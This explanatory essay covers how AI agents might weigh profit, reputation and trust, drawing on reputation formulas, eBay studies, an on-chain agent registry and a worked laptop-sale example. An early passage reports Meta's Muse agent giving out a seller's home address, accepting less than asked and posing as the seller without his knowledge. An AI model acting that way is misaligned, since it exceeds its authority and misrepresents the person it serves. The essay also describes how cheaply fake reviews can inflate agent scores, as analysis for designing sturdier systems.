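# How artificial agents can weigh money, reputation and trust, and why ethical conduct can pay among peers

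## What does an artificial agent weigh when it chooses an action?

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in pursuit of a goal. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) adds that an agent, whether a person or a machine, builds an internal model of its environment and chooses its actions within that model, so anything missing from the model doesn't affect the choice. Many artificial agents today are language-model agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, pursues a task by taking actions over several steps.

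In December 2026, OpenAI gave American ChatGPT Plus subscribers a feature called Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*. As an experiment, a Toronto man had Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, sell a computer keyboard for him. Muse made a deal and told the buyer where to collect the keyboard without the man's knowledge, according to Sataua (2026) in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*.

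An agent doing this kind of work has to weigh different kinds of costs and benefits. A sale brings in money, but how the agent handles it can also affect the seller's reputation among strangers and whether an old customer comes back. Weighing these effects is partly a matter of arithmetic and partly one of ethics. It also raises the older question of whether an agent that cares only about its own interests has reason to deal honestly with others.

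### Values, scales and rules

A value system is the set of things an agent counts as good or bad, together with how it weighs them when it chooses. Writing one for a machine is hard because a program cannot act on a word like "honesty" alone. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier work for mostly using values as labels that a programmer attached to actions. They propose turning each value into a goal that depends on the situation. Gender equality, for example, becomes equal pay and advancement for equal work in the workplace, and an even split of the chores at home. An agent can meet such a goal partially, so a threshold sets how far the goal must be met before the agent is satisfied. The more an agent cares about economic equality, the higher its threshold for that goal.

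Under that approach, an agent selling second-hand goods might treat honesty as the goal that the buyer knows about every serious fault before paying. A warning in the listing's title would fully meet that goal, while one in the last line of a long listing would meet it only partly. Montes and colleagues propose a design without a working agent, but their proposal shows how much a designer must decide before an agent can include a value in its calculations. They also separate values from norms. Each agent has its own values, whereas a norm, such as a marketplace rule that sellers must list known defects, applies to the whole group and works through rewards and punishments.

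A value scale assigns numbers or ranks to one kind of value. For example, dollars measure profit, and a rating from 0 to 100 can measure public standing. A decision rule uses the scores of the available actions to choose one action or a shortlist. One such rule is to take the most profitable action, and another is to reject every action that loses money and let the user pick from the rest.

The best-known decision rule needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, some utility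 function represents them. Kuipers warns that this theorem shows only that a suitable function exists, not that the designer has chosen it. For example, a designer who tells an agent to maximise profit has quite possibly given it the wrong utility function.

### Trust and reputation

Trust is one agent's expectation that a particular other agent will do what the first relies on it to do. Kuipers uses a definition from the research literature in which an agent that trusts another accepts vulnerability because it expects the other to behave well. For example, a buyer who pays before the parcel arrives trusts the seller in this way.

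An agent's reputation is what a group of agents believes about it, pooled from many reports. It can differ from the trust that a particular partner places in the agent. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a customer who believes that car salespeople are generally unreliable but trusts one of them after several good deals in which the information turned out to be accurate. In that example the bad reputation belongs to a whole trade, but an individual seller's reputation can also differ from a partner's trust. A partner may completely trust a seller with a middling public rating, or distrust a highly rated seller that once cheated it.

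Reputation and trust also differ in whom they involve. Reputation reaches strangers. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent buying a plane ticket for its owner from a seller whose prices look suspiciously low. Because the agent has never dealt with the seller, it should look at how the seller has treated others. Trust stays between two parties and depends largely on their history with each other. Losing reputation therefore affects a seller differently from losing trust. A lower rating deters a few buyers, and later good reports can dilute its effect. When a partner leaves, the seller loses all of that partner's future business and has no further chance to make amends.

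To use reputation or trust, an agent needs a memory of how others behaved. Dignum and Dignum judged in 2025 that most agents built on language models lacked one and treated every interaction as new. Since then, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* has described assistants that learn what matters to their users. Remembering a user's preferences still falls short of keeping a record of which sellers delivered.

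Much of the argument about honesty concerns peer agents, meaning agents of roughly similar power who can gain from dealing with one another and can refuse to. Two traders who buy from each other every month are peers, but a large platform and a customer with nowhere else to go are not, because the platform loses almost nothing if the customer refuses.

### Adding up costs and benefits

In ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, an agent lists the consequences of each action, puts a number on each consequence, adds the numbers for each action, and chooses the action with the largest total.

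Suppose an agent is selling a used monitor. One buyer offers $200, but shipping costs $15, which leaves $185. Another offers $190 and will collect it, but there is a 10% chance that this buyer won't turn up and the agent will have to sell the monitor to a dealer for $150. The second offer is worth 0.9 × 190 + 0.1 × 150 = $186 on average, a dollar more than the first, so the agent should take it.

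The method works here because postage, a lower offer and the dealer's fallback, like everything else on the list, can be priced in dollars, and a dollar gained on the sale fully offsets a dollar lost on postage. But if the first buyer is a regular partner, they will be annoyed to lose the monitor and may stop trading. The partner's value has no market price. It depends on how long they would have stayed, what they would have bought, and how easily the agent could find someone else. The agent therefore has no number to use in the second step of the method and can't complete the addition.

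In practice, a program usually goes on to add up the numbers it has. Leaving a consequence out of the sum has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is a strong assumption that nobody chose to make.

In the keyboard sale on Facebook Marketplace, Sataua describes how Muse gave out the seller's home address for an evening pickup and, when the buyer arrived, replied "Yep, I'm here!" for the seller, who was not there. The asking price was 15 Canadian dollars and Muse had accepted less, according to *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The buyer, who had driven for half an hour, waited about twenty minutes, then left and gave the seller a bad rating. It is unclear how much authority the seller had given Muse, and nobody outside Meta knows how it arrived at its messages. But the listing included a price for judging offers and no figure for the buyer's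 wasted time or the seller's reputation.

Kuipers uses a simpler case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, which is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Police hold two partners in crime in separate rooms and offer both the same deal. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets four years. If both refuse, they get one year each, and if both testify, they get three years each. Testifying gives each a shorter sentence whatever the other does. If each weighs only their own prison time, both testify and serve six years between them instead of two.

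Kuipers then adds 1 to the payoff of a player who refuses to testify, because refusing demonstrates trustworthiness, and subtracts 1 from the payoff of a player who testifies. For one of the prisoners, the payoffs change as follows:

| | Partner refuses to testify | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, counting prison only | −1 | −4 |
| Testify, counting prison only | 0 | −3 |
| Refuse, with trustworthiness added | 0 | −3 |
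| Testify, with trustworthiness added | −1 | −4 |

With the extra term, refusing is better in both columns, and two prisoners who each maximise their own payoff end up with the good outcome. Kuipers accepts the objection that this is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma, and says it illustrates his point that when maximising a number produces a result plainly worse than another available one, something has probably been left out of the number.

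That seems to explain the problem correctly, but whether it solves the problem depends heavily on the size of the added term. If the term is 0.4 instead of 1, testifying is again the better choice. The term has to exceed the equivalent of half a year in prison to change the agent's decision. Kuipers chose 1 as an illustration, and a real agent would need a reason for the value it uses.

He also answers critics who want a utility function to contain only "objective" things such as money or jail time. He replies that a poker program that valued its hands by the cards alone would play badly, because good play includes judging whether an opponent is likely to bluff. This example falls short of what he needs, because it shows only that judging an opponent's character helps predict what the opponent will do. It gives no reason for an agent to value its own good character apart from how that character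 affects others, which is a separate question.

### A laptop with a faulty battery

An invented example can illustrate most of these distinctions. A selling agent has a laptop with a battery fault. The agent has a public rating of 80 out of 100 and a partner, another agent it trades with repeatedly. For simplicity, the profit, the rating and the partnership all belong to the selling agent, not to a user it acts for. It can sell the laptop without mentioning the fault ("Silent"), sell it and disclose the fault ("Disclose"), or fix the battery before selling ("Repair").

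| Action | Profit | Change in rating | Chance that the regular partner keeps trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | $100 | −6 | 60% |
| Disclose | $60 | +1 | 90% |
| Repair | $20 | +3 | 95% |

The rating column represents reputation. The last column represents trust indirectly, because the selling agent cannot observe what its partner expects and instead forecasts what the partner will do. Even Repair leaves a 5% chance of losing the partner, who may leave for reasons unrelated to the laptops.

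No action is best on all three measures. Silent makes the most money but does worst on rating and on the chance of keeping the partner. Repair does best on those two but makes the least money. Disclose is second on all three, so an agent that looked only at the best action on each measure would never choose it, which would be a mistake if the agent cares a fair amount about all three. Choosing Disclose over Silent costs $40 and adds 7 rating points and 30 percentage points to the chance of keeping the partner. Choosing Repair over Disclose costs another $40 and adds only 2 rating points and 5 percentage points. The second $40 buys less than the first, but whether either is worth spending depends on how much the agent values a rating point and a partner.

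Muller (2018), in *Economics of Human-AI Ecosystem*, gave an early account of what an agent misses if it counts only profit. He set out a table of the dimensions in which people and machines gain and lose: ethical, financial, emotional and symbolic, along with knowledge, labour and time. The table lists a society's principles and norms under ethical value, and reputation, "trade of values", war, betrayals and crime under ethical costs. Money differs from the other dimensions in his scheme because its gains and losses are measured in the same terms, while the others have scales of their own. He worried that an agent which minimises its costs will often do so at the expense of other values, its own or those of the agents it deals with.

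Silent fits that description well because it earns $40 more than Disclose but lowers the agent's rating and its partner's goodwill. Muller also claims, without evidence, that somebody always bears such losses. His list of ethical costs is loose, since it mixes something an agent can lose (reputation), something it can commit (crime) and something that happens to whole societies (war). He counts reputation only as a cost, although the selling agent can gain it by disclosing or repairing. Still, the table lists a damaged reputation alongside a financial loss and separates the norm from the penalty for breaking it.

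The laptop table does not distinguish them, because it has no column for honesty. It counts honesty only through its effects on the agent's rating points and on whether the partner stays. If the fault could never come to light, the last two columns would presumably favour Silent too, or at least stop counting against it. An agent that valued honesty for its own sake would need a fourth column, and would still have honesty to weigh even if the fault could never be discovered.

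This leaves the selling agent with three problems. First, it has to get the numbers. A rating of 80 comes from a formula that pools other agents' reports, and the 60% is a guess about a partner's future behaviour that could easily be wrong. Second, it has to combine dollars, rating points and probabilities into a decision, although there is no agreed rate of exchange between them and, on some views, no common measure. Third, if it cares only about its own profit, rating and partners, it has to work out whether honesty is ever in its interest and, if so, whether that is true only when others are likely to discover dishonesty.

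## How are trust and reputation turned into numbers, and into money?

The laptop example gave the selling agent a rating of 80 and its partner a 60% chance of staying. A real agent has to work out such figures, mostly from reports about past deals, and then decide how many dollars a few rating points are worth.

### From reports to a score

The simplest score is the share of reports that are good, but it works badly for short records. A seller whose only report is good scores 100% and ranks above a seller with 999 good reports out of 1,000.

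Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that accounts for the length of a seller's record. Suppose each seller has an unknown probability p of satisfying a buyer, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any reports arrive. The chance of a particular sequence of r good and s bad reports is then pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the plausibility of each value of p after the reports is proportional to that expression. The resulting distribution of p is called a beta distribution, and the score is its mean.

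To find the average, multiply the expression by p, add it up over all values of p, and divide by the same sum without the extra p. The area under pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ between 0 and 1 is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. The average is therefore (r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)! divided by r! s! / (r + s + 1)!, and almost everything cancels:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, the formula adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad report to every record. A seller with no reports scores 1/2. A seller with 9 good reports and 1 bad one scores 10/12, or about 0.83, and one with 90 good and 10 bad scores 91/102, or about 0.89. Both have 90% good reports, but the second scores higher because the two imaginary reports affect the score less when there are a hundred real ones than when there are ten.

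The longer record also leaves less doubt. The standard deviation of p, which measures how widely its plausible values spread, is about 0.10 after ten reports and 0.03 after a hundred. A marketplace that publishes only the score hides this difference. A seller with 84 good reports and 16 bad ones scores 85/102, the same as the seller with 9 good and 1 bad, although the longer record provides far more evidence.

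Jøsang and Ismail's example has seven good reports and one bad, which gives 8/10. This is the average value of p. They call it the most likely value, but that is 7/8, where the curve peaks. On a scale of 0 to 100, this record would give the laptop seller its rating of 80. Another bad report would lower the rating to 73, while another good one would raise it only to 82. However long the record, a bad report moves a rating of 80 four times as far as a good one. The changes in the laptop table (−6 for Silent, +1 for Disclose) are invented, but there too the loss is larger than the gain. Each report moves the rating less when the record is longer. A seller who reached 80 with 79 good reports and 19 bad ones would lose less than a point from one more bad report.

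Sellers also change over time, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of all earlier reports each time a new one arrives. At 1 all reports count equally, and at 0 only the latest counts. With a factor of 0.9, a seller with one bad report followed by nine good ones scores 84, or 77 if the bad report comes last.

A marketplace can also give more weight to reports on expensive sales and to reports from well-regarded reviewers. Jøsang and Ismail recall three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. If eBay had weighted reports by the value of the sale, small honest sales would have raised the men's ratings less.

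### Trust that depends on what the truster cares about

The Beta score records only whether past buyers were satisfied, and different buyers may want different things. It also helps little in a new situation, where past behaviour may be a poor guide. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) proposes judging an agent partly by its values. One agent's trust in another, for a particular action, is a weighted sum of a reliability score from past behaviour and a value score. To calculate the value score, the first agent counts the values it shares with the other and subtracts the number of its own values that conflict with the other's.

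Suppose a buyer of the laptop cares about candour, careful packing and a low price. The seller cares about candour, careful packing and a high margin, which conflicts with a low price. With two shared values and one conflict, the buyer's value score for the seller is 2 − 1 = 1. A dealer who wants the laptop for parts and cares only about a low price shares no values with the seller and has one conflict, so the dealer's score is 0 − 1 = −1. The buyer and the dealer trust the seller differently even though the seller's past behaviour is the same for both.

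Trust under this model need not be mutual. In one of Chhogyal and colleagues' examples, two of the second agent's values conflict with a single value of the first. The first agent gives the second a trust score of 2 − 1 = 1, and the second gives the first a score of 2 − 2 = 0.

They also consider an agent that hires on someone else's behalf. A customer asks a carpenter for a red chair, and the carpenter has to find a painter. A cautious carpenter gives credit only for values that all three share, and subtracts every conflict the painter has with either the carpenter or the customer. A bold carpenter subtracts the same conflicts but also gives credit for values the painter shares with just one of them. The painter scores −1 under the cautious rule, 0 under the bold rule, and 1 if the carpenter ignores the customer's values. An agent buying for a user faces the same choice, and a seller who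 suits the agent may suit the user much less.

The model requires an agent to know other agents' values, which it rarely does. Chhogyal and colleagues assume that designers program values in explicitly, but a stranger's agent may not disclose its values, or may lie about them. The count also gives every value equal importance, so a shared taste for neat packaging offsets a conflict over honesty. The designer also has to convert the count before adding it to the reliability score, because the score is a probability, while the count can be negative or larger than 1.

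### A public registry of agents, and how cheaply its scores move

Agents can already look up scores for other agents they don't know. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public databases that no single operator controls. Anyone can register an agent, and others can leave feedback on it as a number and a free-text label. The registry went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026.

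Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and feedback on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

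Almost all the feedback records cited neither a payment nor a task: 98.7% on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base, and effectively all on BNB Smart Chain. The reviewers might still have used the agents without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the Base reviewers had ever paid anyone using the type of payment common among agents there. Only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have paid in another way, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

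Xiong and colleagues then worked out how much it would cost to raise an agent's score to 90, a level that a cautious buyer might use as a cut-off. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has n ratings that average m on a scale of 0 to 100, it needs n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90) extra ratings of 100, rounded up, to reach 90. Among agents with ratings of this kind, the median agent on each blockchain needed one extra rating, and between 68% and 88% needed five or fewer. The median cost of submitting one record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, or 259 times the cost of the record.

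One record can change an agent's rating so much partly because agents have so few. The average rated agent had two records on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain. If the laptop seller had a rating of 80 from ten reports, it would need ten more reports with top marks to reach 90, which would cost 55 cents on Ethereum or under 3 cents on Base. A single record with a value of 190 would also raise the average to 90, because the registry sets practically no limit on the numbers it accepts. False records can lower a rating too. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one record of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

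The only rule against fake praise is that owners and operators may not rate their own agents, and an owner can get around it by opening a new account. Xiong and colleagues traced the source of each reviewer account's first funds and flagged groups of accounts that shared a source. The flagged accounts made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source of funds is suspicious but doesn't prove that the reviews are fake. If they are fake, removing them would leave 77.9% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no valid ratings, but only 15.8% on Ethereum.

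The designers of ERC-8004 warned that the plain average was easy to manipulate, and they never offered it as a measure of trustworthiness. They expected other services to filter the reviewers and calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues reply that those services mostly don't exist yet, and that any such service would have to start from the same feedback.

Switching to the Beta formula would not help much, because it also counts every fake report. Weighting reports by the value of the sale, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, would help more. Feedback that cites no payment would get no weight, so a cheat would have to move real money to get a report counted. Accomplices could still pay each other back and forth, and an honest registry would start out nearly empty.

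### What a rating point is worth

Suppose the laptop seller's rating does reflect its conduct. To compare rating points with the $40 it gives up by disclosing the fault, the seller needs to value them in dollars. The usual approach is to treat reputation as an asset, like a shop in a good location, and value it by the future trade it brings.

If the agent makes ten sales a month and buyers pay $0.05 more per sale for each rating point, one point brings in $0.50 a month. Income in later months counts for less, because the agent would rather have money now and may not still be trading by then. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next month's income counts compared with this month's. With δ at 0.9, the point's income counts as 50 cents for this month, 45 cents for next month, 40.5 cents for the month after, and so on, for a total of 0.50 / (1 − 0.9), or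 $5. This total depends heavily on δ. It would be $2.50 with δ at 0.8 and $10 with δ at 0.95.

The partner has a price on the same principle. If its trade brings in $20 of profit a month, then with δ at 0.9 that trade is worth $200. The agent multiplies this by the chance that the partner stays. All three columns of the laptop table are now in dollars:

| Action | Profit | Rating change at $5 a point | Chance of keeping the partner × $200 | Total |
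|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | $100 | −$30 | $120 | $190 |
| Disclose | $60 | $5 | $180 | $245 |
| Repair | $20 | $15 | $190 | $225 |

Disclose comes out best, $55 ahead of Silent and $20 ahead of Repair. An agent that looked only at profit would have chosen Silent.

Since the $5 and the $200 are guesses, it is worth asking how wrong they could be before the choice changed. Write v for the price of a rating point and T for the value of the partner's trade. Disclose is worth 60 + v + 0.9T and Silent is worth 100 − 6v + 0.6T, so Disclose beats Silent whenever

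7v + 0.3T > 40

The 7 is the difference in rating points between the two actions, the 0.3 is the difference in the chance of keeping the partner, and the 40 is the profit lost by being honest. At the assumed prices, the left side is 35 + 60 = 95, more than twice the 40 needed for Disclose to be the better choice.

If the partner's trade (T) is worth $200, the partner adds $60 to the case for Disclose. That exceeds Silent's $40 advantage even if a rating point is worth nothing, so the agent can choose between the two without knowing the value of a point (v). Reputation alone would not be enough with v at $5. Without the partner, Silent would be worth $70 and Disclose $65, and a point would have to be worth more than $5.71 for Disclose to win. With the partner, Disclose can win even if the estimate of the partner's behaviour is well off. With v at $5 and T at $200, it stays ahead unless the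 chance of keeping the partner after a silent sale is above 87.5%, rather than the estimated 60%.

Repair beats Disclose only if 2v + 0.05T exceeds 40. If the partner is worth $200, a rating point must be worth more than $15. A seller profits from disclosing the fault over a wide range of prices, but from fixing the battery only if the seller's rating is unusually valuable.

### What buyers actually pay for a good name

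The figure of five cents a point is invented. The best attempts to measure a real one come from eBay, where researchers can see both a seller's rating and the price of each sale. Simply comparing high-rated and low-rated sellers would be misleading, because high-rated sellers tend to be more experienced and may write better listings or answer questions faster.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names. An established dealer in vintage postcards, with a score above 2,000 and a single negative report, prepared 200 matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names with no history. He gave buyers the same service under every name. After dropping two pairs because of a pricing slip, Resnick and colleagues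 found that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The established name sold 63% of its lots, against 56% for the new names.

The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%, so the experiment supports a modest premium but doesn't establish its size. Some of the premium may also come from old customers' trust rather than from public reputation. Buyers who had left feedback for the dealer before the experiment made up 24% of bidders on lots listed under his own name, but only 11% on lots listed under the new names (counting each bidder once per lot). A selling agent that used the estimated premium to value its rating, then added the value of its regular partner, could be counting some of the same goodwill twice.

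In a smaller experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new names one or two negative reports and offered another 35 matched pairs of lots. They expected the complaints to hurt sales, but 40% of the lots listed under names with complaints sold, compared with 46% of the others. That difference is too small to mean much with so few sales, and prices showed no clear effect either. Their best guess is that buyers didn't click through to the details. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive reports minus the number of negative ones, and one or two complaints barely changed that number.

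Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found a much larger effect by following eBay sellers over time. When a seller received its first negative report, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. If those rates lasted four weeks, sales of $100 a week would fall to about $72 instead of rising to $122. Later negative reports had much less effect and arrived 25% faster than the first.

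The study did not assign negative reports at random, so part of the fall may have come from the problem in the seller's business that prompted the complaint. Later complaints arrived faster, which fits that explanation but also fits sellers making less effort once their record is no longer spotless. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay. Sellers received more complaints than usual just before leaving, when those who planned to leave had little reason to protect their reputations.

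The way eBay displays ratings may explain part of the difference between the two studies. According to Resnick and colleagues, an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's work found that a seller's percentage of negative reports affected prices only after eBay began to show it in 2003. If so, the price of a rating point depends partly on the website's design, and an agent that learned what a point was worth on one marketplace could be badly wrong after a redesign.

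### The premium as the return on a good name

Buyers pay more to an established seller because they expect fewer problems. Two economic models from around 1980 explain why the seller also needs this premium.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market where firms care only about money and no courts enforce promises about quality. Customers can't check quality before they buy, but as soon as a firm cheats one of them, they all hear about it and never buy its high-quality goods again. In an ordinary competitive market, this punishment doesn't keep firms honest. The price falls until it only just covers costs, so an honest firm earns nothing extra from staying in business and loses nothing when its customers leave. A firm stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the future income it would lose, discounted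 to today, is larger than the one-off gain from cheating.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, works out how large the premium must be. Each firm sells one item per period, and its reputation is the quality of the last item it sold. Let c be the cost of supplying good quality, c₀ the cost of the lowest quality that anyone may sell, p the price of a good-quality item, and r the interest rate per period (a different r from the number of good reports). A firm that stays honest forever earns p − c in every period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. A firm that cheats once and leaves the market earns p − c₀. Honesty is at least as profitable when

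p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

Competition from new firms keeps the price from going any higher, so the premium is exactly r(c − c₀).

Suppose a refurbished phone in good condition costs $200 to supply, a barely working one costs $120, and the interest rate is 5% per period. The good phone has to sell for at least $204, because at any lower price cheating pays better. At $204, an honest seller earns $4 per period forever, which is worth $84 today. A cheat who supplies the $120 phone instead makes the same $84 on one sale.

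In Shapiro's model, the $4 premium is also the return on a seller's investment in its good name. Nobody trusts a newcomer yet, so it has to sell its first good phone at the price of a bad one, $120, and loses $80. After that it earns $4 per period, a 5% return on the $80. The seller isn't overcharging, since over its lifetime it only gets back what it spent building its name.

In the same model, a good name is more expensive to maintain when buyers take longer to discover poor quality. If they take three periods rather than one to discover a bad phone, a cheat can collect the high price three times, so the premium has to rise from $4 to about $12.60. A battery fault that appears only after months of use therefore calls for a higher premium than a cracked screen, which the buyer sees on opening the box. The premium also has to be higher when reputations update slowly or sales are infrequent.

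Both models rely on strong assumptions. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat cannot return under a new name, and they say that the premium would have to be higher if customers forgot or failed to tell one another. They also assume that customers stop buying from a cheat, without asking whether this is always in the customers' interest. A firm that cheats may also sell more units at the high price before word gets out. At an interest rate of 5%, Klein and Leffler's premium still deters cheating as long as the cheat's extra output is less than 20 times its normal output. That condition is easy for a factory to meet, but it may be harder to rely on for a software agent, which can post thousands of listings in an hour.

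It is unclear whether eBay's premium of roughly 8% is large enough to deter cheating. Resnick and colleagues point out that the answer depends on how much a seller gains from each fraud, how many sales it takes to build a strong rating, and how many frauds it takes to ruin one, none of which their experiment measured.

### Where the prices stop working

In the laptop calculation, every lost rating point cost $5, whether the rating fell by one point or by six. In reality, the value of a point probably varies. Resnick and colleagues summarise fifteen earlier studies of eBay. In one of them, on golf clubs, Livingston found that the first positive reports raised prices far more than later ones did. In a study of collectible coins, Lucking-Reiley and colleagues found that a third negative report cut the price by 11%, about $19 on the average coin, while positive reports had no effect. The dealer's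 $1.20 premium averages 0.06 cents for each of his 2,000 points, but his last hundred points very probably earned him far less than his first hundred.

Cut-offs make the problem worse. The Silent option would lower the laptop seller's rating from 80 to 74. If many buyers filter out sellers below 75, the sixth lost point could cost more than the other five together, and the $30 in the table would be much too low. For a seller whose rating stays well above every cut-off, the same price per point would be too high. A price per point is reasonable for small changes near the rating where it was measured. For a larger change, an agent should compare the income it expects at each rating, here 80 and 74.

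A good name in one trade may count for little in another. A rating earned by selling laptops is some evidence of honesty in general but hardly any of skill at translation, and in Chhogyal and colleagues' model trust always concerns a particular action. On ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents that appeared on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because feedback differs between blockchains. The common labels on BNB Smart Chain concern conversational qualities such as personality, while on Base the leading label is trust and many of the others concern risk. The scores also reflect so little real trade that they would probably fail to match in any case. Still, an agent that plans to move to a new market cannot assume its rating will carry over.

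The most serious gap is that the score doesn't account for the size of the deal. A Beta score of 0.83 estimates how often a seller satisfies its buyers, but that rate may not be the same for a $10 purchase as for a $10,000 one. The seller's temptation to cheat grows with the amount, as it did for the men with the fake painting. In Shapiro's model, the phone seller's good name is worth $84, so ruining it would pay for a gain of $500 but not for one of $50. When a buyer stakes more just because the score is high, the score becomes a less reliable guide.

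*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) proposes limiting payments directly. It replaces the single public score with a network of links between agents, each with a capacity in dollars that shows how much one agent trusts another. The first capacities come from a small group of agents that the designers assume to be honest. After that, a buyer's capacity towards a seller grows when the buyer pays the seller and reports that it is satisfied. A buyer can pay a stranger only through chains of links that lead to that stranger, and only up to the unused capacity along them. The payment reserves the capacity it uses until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback frees that capacity for other payments, while negative feedback removes it permanently.

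Suppose a cheat has links to two honest agents, each with a capacity of $10. The cheat invents four more identities and links them to one another with capacities of $1,000. Every payment from an honest agent to any of these identities must still cross one of the two $10 links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with the whole group. On ERC-8004, by contrast, the cheat could use four invented reviewers to set a seller's score to whatever it wanted.

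Malicious buyers could exploit this design by paying through honest agents' links and then complaining to use up the links' capacity. Zhang and colleagues respond by limiting the length of the chains and making capacity cost money. Attackers can get into the honest part of the network only by first paying honest sellers, and each complaint uses up some of the access they bought. With chains of at most four links, for example, each dollar of that access can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents.

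Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from real Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 fake identities, and losses stayed within the limit. Approving an ordinary payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at current Ethereum prices. That is small for someone buying a laptop but large for many agents on Base, where Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent had received $0.70 in total. The limit depends on the honesty of the agents that start the network and on how carefully the others extend trust. It caps a buyer's loss but doesn't predict it, so a buyer with $20 of capacity towards a seller still has to estimate how likely the seller is to deliver before deciding whether to spend the $20.

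## Why can changing the scale change the decision?

The laptop seller could add its three columns because it had valued a rating point at $5 and its partner's trade at $200. A program without those dollar values could still add the raw figures in the table. Its choice would then depend on how the marketplace displays ratings, since a rating of 80 out of 100 becomes 800 on a site that scores out of 1,000.

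### Three kinds of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how far their numbers can change without losing information. Three of its types matter here.

An ordinal scale records only order. Numbering the runners in a race 1, 2 and 3 shows who beat whom, and 1, 5 and 40 would show the same thing. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice a rise from 10 °C to 15 °C, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. A profit of $100 is twice a profit of $50, whether it is counted in dollars, cents or euros.

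An ordinal scale permits any relabelling that keeps the order. An interval scale permits multiplying every number by the same positive amount and adding a constant, while a ratio scale permits only the multiplication. Measurement theorists call a conclusion meaningful if it stays true after every permitted change.

Averages of star ratings often fail this test. Suppose one seller has ratings of 5, 5 and 1 stars and another has three ratings of 4. The second has the higher average, 4 against 3.7. But if stars record only order, a website could just as well count five stars as 10 points, and then the first seller would have the higher average, 7 against 4. The first seller has the higher median (the middle rating) under both systems. Stevens noted that an item at the median stays at the median under any change of scale that preserves order, while an item at the mean may not stay at the mean.

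Dollars form a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero but no fixed unit. The probability scale is fixed at both ends, because 0 means impossible and 1 means certain, so doubling every probability would make no sense. Writing 0.6 as 60% changes only the notation, but a program that adds the number to a sum in dollars will get a different total if it uses 60 instead of 0.6.

The seller's rating is harder to assign to a type of scale. If it is a Beta score, it estimates the probability of satisfying a buyer. But the seller wants to know how valuable a given rating is, and the eBay studies suggest that a point isn't worth the same at every rating. As a measure of value to the seller, the rating may be only ordinal.

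### Adding the laptop table in different units

Scalarisation combines scores on several scales into one number, usually with a weighted sum. If the seller gives every unit a weight of 1, a dollar, a rating point and a percentage point all count the same, and Silent scores 100 − 6 + 60 = 154. On a site that rates out of 1,000, the same fall in the rating is 60 points, and Silent scores only 100.

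| Action | Rating out of 100 | Rating out of 1,000 | Rating out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 154 | 100 | −440 |
| Disclose | 151 | 160 | 250 |
| Repair | 118 | 145 | 415 |

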